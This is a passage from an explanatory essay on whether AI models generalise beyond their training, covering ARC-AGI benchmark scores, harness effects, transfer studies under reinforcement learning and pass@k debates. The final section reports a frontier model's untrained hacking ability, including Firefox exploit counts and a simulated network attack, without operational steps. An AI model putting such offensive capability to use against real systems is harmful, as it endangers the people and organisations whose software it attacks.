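A model might well make up for missing skills more easily than missing facts. Nobody can work out from text written before 1931 who won the 1952 US presidential election. But a model that can read code, form hypotheses and test them has most of what it needs to find a security flaw, even if it has never read about one.

Some of the evidence fits this. On Luo and colleagues' list of events, talkie could date and describe a third of those from before its training cutoff and none from after it, yet it did about as well as its modern twin in basic language and numeracy. The filtered biology models lost knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it. Kimi kept most of its improvement at hacking when its training left out lessons in hacking.

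talkie's attempts at Python fit less well. Programming is a skill, and talkie already had some of its components, such as arithmetic and following instructions. A few examples still weren't enough for it to write anything longer than a line without copying. One reason may be that programming also depends on many arbitrary facts. In the cipher problem, for instance, "ord" turns a letter into a number and "chr" turns it back, which nobody could deduce from a book published in 1930. Hacking has its own facts as well, but Kimi had probably picked up many of them in pretraining.

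The distinction between facts and skills is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. The models that lacked the facts were small and had never trained on them, while the large model that kept a skill probably had examples of it in its pretraining data. A fair test would remove a body of facts and examples of a skill from the same model's data at the same stage of training, then measure how much of each the model still had.

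An easier test would be to add a short Python manual to talkie's prompt, explaining what each command does, and run the programming problems again. If talkie then wrote longer programs, missing facts had been limiting it. If it still wrote only single lines and small edits, it probably can't put the steps together, or can't yet learn a new language from a description.

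## How well do models handle tasks designed to be new?

Removing a subject from a model's training data is expensive, and usually only the developer can do it. Outsiders can instead test a model on tasks written after its training ended. François Chollet designed the best-known tests of this kind, the ARC-AGI series, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how he defines intelligence. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests and keeps the tasks used for its official scores private.

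### Puzzles and games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle that contains coloured rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. Each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Solvers need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, not language or facts about the world. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, and 75% of human attempts succeeded.

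ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. In the game tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no explanation of the controls, what the guards do or how to win, and has to find out by acting. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

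According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and rejected a pair if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This rule is lenient, because two games can share most of their solution and still pass. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 80 lines, a joint program needs 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than the combined 200.

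The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

Suppose that a game has five levels and that the human baseline is 20 actions on each. A model that takes 25 actions on each of the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (20/25)² = 64% on the levels it completed. The five levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so

game score = 0.64 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 ≈ 26%

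The human baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so 100% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores since May 2025

Models went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on ARC-AGI-2 in about a year, and on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months.

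| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% or 81% | 97.7% |
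| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its analyses of individual models. For Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79%, while Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports 81.2%. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so o3, which scored below that, had shown essentially no ability on it.

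### What the adapted setup changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the software deleted the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

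The adapted setup gives the model no information about the games, but it keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been.

The effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score rises from 62.7% in the standard setup to 99.9% in the adapted one. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup at its highest reasoning level. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so this gain probably came mostly from better storage of what had happened in the game.

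The model was the same in both setups, so the jump came from better elicitation, meaning the adapted setup drew out abilities the model already had. The adapted setup gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember their earlier thoughts while they play. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike. That setup also tests the useful skill of choosing what to write down before losing access to everything else.

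In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a human tester attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. The action counts also leave out whatever Astra learned in training, which could have included many similar games.

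### Wider generalisation or practice with the format?

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing its private questions. The model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, very little in the private set would be unfamiliar to the model.

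The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given puzzles as grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, and the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. But ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, so Gemini could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages. This shows that Gemini had learned the format, which is much weaker than showing that Google trained it on millions of puzzles.

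Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition. That is close to the 37.6% that Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading commercial model, had scored a year earlier. The small model is less than a hundredth the size of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and presumably learned little except how to solve such puzzles. A narrowly specialised model can therefore solve a good part of ARC-AGI-2.

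Models that do well on the puzzles also don't always do well on the games. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scores 61.8% and 0.17%. If these models had a broad ability to handle new problems, the gap should be smaller. However, the games also require exploration and a good memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a poor setup can make a model score far below its ability.

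It would be harder to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a few tricks. The foundation hired researchers to build software around models for a small set of public games, then tried the software on other games. One version, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Chollet predicted that leading models would master the test in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". They took about half that time, which could be explained by either targeted training or an ability to handle new games.

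*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose learning is easier to follow. It runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without internet access. On each game, the agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files it can consult later. Nobody trained the model on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Some of the credit belongs to Frieder, who designed the system for these tests, and one of the two submissions chosen for each test used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. But the agent still had to discover the rules of each game rather than recall them.

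The scores are good evidence that leading models can work out the rules of a game they have never played, at least when the game is small and predictable. They don't show how the models would cope with an unfamiliar kind of task. ARC Prize says the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he argues that the key question is how robust its ability is, and he suspects that it does best where answers can be verified.

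### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to make a new task is to change a rule in one that models do well. How far their scores drop then suggests how much of their skill depended on the usual version.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on altered versions of 11 familiar tasks. One was addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but much worse than on the originals. The models had learned something about addition in general and a good deal that worked only in base 10. People would also be slower and less accurate in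 base 9, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a model was reciting.

Later tests used harder problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 of the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. A simple change lets the original method still work, much as factoring solves both x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x² − 7x + 12 = 0. A hard change keeps the wording similar but makes the original method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points on the hard versions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. *MATH-Perturb* found that models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. The hard versions were also inherently more difficult, which accounts for some of the drop.

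The models in both studies are far behind those of late 2026, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current systems. But the weakness may persist in milder forms. For example, Qwen3-4B did worse on HellaSwag when researchers merely reworded the benchmark's scenes in an older style. ARC-AGI-3 games don't test for this problem, because they have no familiar version that could mislead the model.

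### Small models with known training data

Experiments with small models avoid uncertainty about training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes EAPPL. The training examples applied two operations in a row and wrote out the intermediate step, as a chatbot does when it reasons before answering.

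The models were perfect on the combinations they had trained on. They almost always failed on a combination missing from the training data, even when they had used both operations in other combinations. They also did badly when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes they wrote out plausible steps and then gave the wrong answer. A small amount of fine-tuning on the new combination quickly fixed the failure, but the researchers interpret this as an extension of what the model had trained on, not as a sign that it could reason more generally.

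This is good evidence that a model can write convincing steps without having learned a rule that works elsewhere, but weak evidence that large models fail in the same way. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, so the small models could learn each pair separately instead of learning how to combine operations in general. Large models are trained on far more combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new combinations, so the type of training may matter too. The small models also had no other knowledge to use, whereas a large model asked to shift letters can draw on explanations of ciphers, programs that implement them and practice at checking its own work.

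The experiment is most useful as a warning that how new a task looks to a person may not match how new it is to a model. An untrained pair of operations lay outside everything these models had learned, although a person would see it as a tiny change. A leading model's training distribution may also cover tasks that people find bizarre.

### New theorems

A model's training data cannot contain the answer to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification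 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days after the proof's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. For a table with 20 rows, a standard method finds it in a few thousand steps, while the definition of the permanent adds up

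20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 products

Mathematicians have better methods for computing the permanent, but these also become impractical as the table grows. The AI proofs show that every method using only additions and multiplications has this problem, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

These results show that models can do more than retrieve what people already know. But going beyond human knowledge is different from going beyond the training domain. Mathematics is a trained domain, since it is common in pretraining data, central to post-training and a deliberate target for developers. A new proof can consist entirely of familiar kinds of steps arranged in a way nobody had found, as Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills would predict.

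Automatic checking also helps, because a model can try thousands of approaches and each failure uses only computing time. Lean can reject a false step, but it can't identify which of many true statements is worth proving on the way to the Riemann hypothesis. A blind search would never finish, so someone or something has to choose. The proof is therefore evidence of what Byrnes calls discernment, although Alpöge supplied some of it. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude's share of the discernment could still be specific to mathematics, built up from enormous numbers of checked proofs.

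GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow a rare comparison between mathematics and another domain. In July 2026 it could prove a famous conjecture, but even with its memory restored it scored 38.3% on simple games where the average tester scored an estimated 48%. Its exceptional mathematical ability had not made it exceptional at learning games. GPT-6 Astra overtook people two months later, but we don't know what OpenAI changed in training, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from better general reasoning or from practice with games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the games and the new proofs draw on the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration. That could be true even if developers had to train those abilities separately for each domain.

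Before most of these results, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning works wherever the model has enough knowledge of the domain and the domain provides an exact check on answers. The proofs are consistent with this claim but don't test it, because mathematics meets both conditions about as fully as any subject can. A newly discovered disease doesn't meet the first condition because a model would have too little knowledge of it, and a contract dispute doesn't meet the second because no program can certify the right outcome.

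## Does reinforcement learning in one domain improve other domains?

Outsiders can't tell how much GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at mathematics helped it with games, because they don't know what OpenAI trained it on. With smaller open models, researchers can train in one domain and measure the effect on others. In some experiments, training on mathematics improved programming, planning and conversation, but in others it lowered scores on a group of tests that included law and medicine.

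### Practice and imitation

Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems using different methods. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
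|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health care | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

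Both copies became much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised all eight of the other scores, though the score for following instructions barely rose. Imitation lowered six of those eight scores.

Huan and colleagues summarise these results with a transferability index, which is the transfer ratio based on relative gains, multiplied by 100. On the last four tests in the table, which need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation. For science, programming, planning and health care, the researchers report +79.6 for reinforcement learning and +68.6 for imitation, although the scores in their table give about 84 and 86. The planning test again accounts for nearly all of this transfer. Without that test, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for imitation. Mathematics practice therefore helped with other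 kinds of reasoning, but much less than the published index suggests.

The researchers also tested more than 20 public models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. In a later version of the study, they attribute it to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself. They conclude that supervised training also transfers well if it is on-policy. This makes sense because learning from its own attempts mostly makes some of a model's existing behaviour more common. A model that imitates someone else has to match every word, including those that reflect habits unrelated to mathematics. In the experiment with Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed its use of many words irrelevant to the task.

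Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, describe an extreme case of damage from imitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Before training, it recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true. After imitating 1,000 counterexamples, it recognised none of the theorems as true and made up counterexamples to them instead. Reinforcement learning on more false statements then raised the figure to 65%, even though the training still included no true ones. But when the reward gave partial credit for counterexamples that met only some of the conditions, the figure reached only 34%. Reinforcement learning can therefore also damage or preserve other skills, depending on what is rewarded.

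### Which domains help which?

Hu and colleagues found much less transfer. They compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the trained domains and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Results varied widely between models. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other domains, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points in programming and 24 in other domains.

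Hu and colleagues therefore trained models themselves. They gave separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend on broad knowledge. The mathematics copy improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and got worse by 1.8 points in the other domains combined. It improved at programming but got worse on the group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between domains with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and code, which both rely on exact steps, but not to domains that require more interpretation.

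This explanation doesn't fit well with the result for the copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects, which got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-heavy subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that fields such as law and medicine have little in common, so training on some of them doesn't help with the rest. A model this small may also lack the facts to answer many of the questions, however well it reasons.

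The choice of starting model may explain much of the disagreement between Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' small model had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so it could probably work through problems step by step. Huan and colleagues' model had not had this training, and learning to work step by step could help it in almost any domain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model that hadn't imitated DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy in other domains rose by 1.4 points. This fits the explanation, but the gain is small and Hu and colleagues' two models differ in other ways.

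What the model learned in pretraining may also affect which domains improve. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on another domain. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do without running it ("simulation") only when they trained on those tasks directly.

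The difference is clearest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" to work out who lives where. Three public 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less. Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39%. The scoring gives partial credit, so scores this low may mean that the other models often failed to format their answers as required.

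Cheng and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 learned so much mathematics, code and science in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning could bring those skills out. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this, because the company hasn't published the pretraining data. But the explanation fits their finding that training in other domains helped much more with easy tests, such as basic programming exercises, than with hard ones, such as the American mathematics competition AIME.

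The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored higher on AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on the basic programming exercises (73.1% compared with 82.3%). So whether training in one domain helps or hurts performance in another may depend on which problems researchers choose.

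Later studies disagree about whether mathematics is a good source of transfer. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on nearly the same six domains, with 1,000 problems each. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. Overall, mathematics was among the least useful sources of transfer. Yang and colleagues think this is because pretraining had already included so much mathematics that further training only refined a specialised skill. The gain in simulation from training on tables also conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models need training on simulation itself to improve at it.

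*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Among the four domains it compares, training on one improved another in nine of the twelve possible cases. Training on mathematics helped most, improving all three of the other domains and raising general reasoning by 25.9 points. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered mathematics by 4.0 points. There is probably no fixed ranking of domains, because how much training on one helps depends on what the model already knows and what it has to do next.

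Training on many domains at once gives more consistent results. Cheng and colleagues found that training on an even mixture of all six domains usually worked as well as training on the tested domain alone, and sometimes better. Yang and colleagues' mixed-domain model beat every single-domain model in every domain, but it was trained on six times as many problems.

### Conversation and mathematics

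No program can check the quality of advice about a difficult colleague, so to train models for conversation, developers use a reward model, a separate AI model that scores responses by how much people would probably like them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
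|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Imitating chats | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

The conversation score is the percentage of responses that another language model chose over a reference model's, after a correction for length. Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat did.

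Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to score correct and well-reasoned answers higher, so chat training also rewarded good reasoning. But nearly identical gains from such different training suggest that much of the improvement came from drawing out abilities the model already had. Most of the mathematics and programming gains appeared within the first 1,000 prompts, which seems too few to teach much mathematics from scratch, and the chat prompts weren't chosen to teach it.

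Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning, not just its formatting. On the mathematics test, it reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training directly on mathematics still helped more with the hardest problems. It raised the average score on three AIME exams to 14.3%, while chat training raised it only to 11.7%.

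The advantage of chat training in conversation is less surprising, because its reward was similar to the test. The reward model predicts human preferences, and the conversation test uses another model's preferences. The mathematics training used no such reward, yet it raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%. That's a large transfer, though it was probably easy to achieve because the original model had never learned to behave like a chatbot.

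### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested transfer in the opposite direction. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with no prior reinforcement learning and trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as connecting islands with bridges. They then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

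| Stage of training | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| With a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The last two rows show alternative ways of continuing from the imitation stage. Each step is a difference of only six or seven problems, so luck could explain part of any one step, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 16 to 36.

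The model had already seen plenty of mathematics in its earlier training data, and the puzzles didn't teach it any more. To find out what had changed, the researchers labelled each step of the model's written reasoning as, for example, a calculation, a check or a guess to test. The model went from checking its work about once in every ten mathematics solutions before the puzzles to four times per solution after imitating the puzzle solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of its longest unbroken runs of setting up, calculating and checking, but cut tentative guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions brought both behaviours back.

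This is some of the best evidence that a model can apply a way of working learned in one domain to another. It also shows that imitation doesn't always prevent transfer, perhaps because this model had few useful behaviours to lose. But the researchers tested only mathematics and larger puzzles, so the training may have done undetected damage to conversation or other skills.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

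The dispute over elicitation turns mostly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance per attempt will therefore solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Training can raise a model's average success rate in one attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises the chance to 60% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

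In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning did better than the original models with one attempt at a problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more likely to find solutions they could already find, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

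Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate for any number of attempts. A stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the student would never have tried. Copying them can still disturb the student's other skills, so this result is consistent with the damage from imitation that Huan and colleagues found.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives more support to the elicitation view. A small mathematics model got 29 school-level problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the original model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training did more, with another 2,000 steps raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the marking ignored formatting mistakes.

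### Replies to the elicitation view

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, according to another language model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after reinforcement learning than before, at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

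Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the original model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Their findings and Wen and colleagues' could both be right, because a model can sometimes produce correct solutions but do so much less often than its trained version.

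Other experiments have found problems that only the trained model solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that models learned to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but that they lost the ability to solve a larger number of others as training went on. Training on harder problems raised pass@256, while training on easier problems, which the model already solved more often, tended to lower it.

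A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it has about a 60% chance (0.998^256) of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 without any training. The improvement from training on hard problems is therefore better evidence of new ability than the list of newly solved problems.

The result also depends on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fell behind the model it was trained from after about 64 attempts per problem, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. Both sizes gained on zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model. Early in training, the number of mathematics problems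 it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose. Later, that number grew little, but the model became more reliable. It also learned faster than a 104-billion-parameter model, reaching 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, compared with 72% after 5,200 steps for the smaller model.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers used imitation to teach some models to reason only forwards from the start of a problem, some only backwards from the goal, and some to use either strategy. Reinforcement learning then taught the models with both strategies to choose the better one for each problem. Models with one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at 50% to 60% and they didn't discover the other strategy.

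The distinction between reliability and ability is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes it has gained the ability to do the whole task. A safety test that gave the earlier model only a few attempts at the whole task would not reveal how close it was to this ability.

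### Why the results differ

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that reinforcement learning has two effects. It first quickly teaches general habits, such as writing out steps, checking them and finishing with a clear answer, which help wherever the model already has relevant knowledge. It then slowly builds skill at the particular kind of problem in training, and this skill carries over only to domains with similar problems.

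This explains why chat practice raised mathematics scores as much as mathematics practice did in Yin and colleagues' experiment, although mathematics practice helped more on the hardest problems. It also explains why Hu and colleagues found little transfer in a model already trained to imitate a strong reasoner, and why the gap between trained and untrained domains widened as training continued. If the explanation is right, mathematics training should improve other domains much more in a freshly pretrained model than in one that developers have already trained heavily after pretraining, such as today's leading models.

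A domain the model knows well from pretraining can improve after training in almost any other domain, but training in it may do little for other domains. That would reconcile Cheng and colleagues' finding that mathematics improves easily after training in other domains with Yang and colleagues' finding that training in mathematics helps other domains little. It doesn't explain the large transfer from mathematics reported in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds*, so the starting model and the choice of tests must also matter.

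The biggest limitation of these experiments is their small scale. Apart from a few models with 32 billion parameters, they used models with 1.5 to 14 billion, often trained on only a few thousand problems. Leading models are far larger and are trained on many more kinds of task. Size could help transfer, because a larger model has more relevant knowledge for general habits to draw on. But it could also hinder transfer, since the larger models that Hu and colleagues compared gained more in their trained domains than outside them. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters, but they tested it only on mathematics.

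## Do leading models gain major skills that nobody trained them for?

Leading models train on far more data and many more kinds of task than the small models in most transfer experiments, so they could gain major skills as a by-product of their training. The best-known possible example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before similar models became widely available.

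Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws.

### The size of the jump

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In one test, the models tried to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, for known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In another, the models started from about 7,000 places in open-source software, and the researchers used a five-level scale to grade the worst failure each model could cause. The UK AI Security Institute also tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,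 which would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Failures at the most severe level | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attacks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

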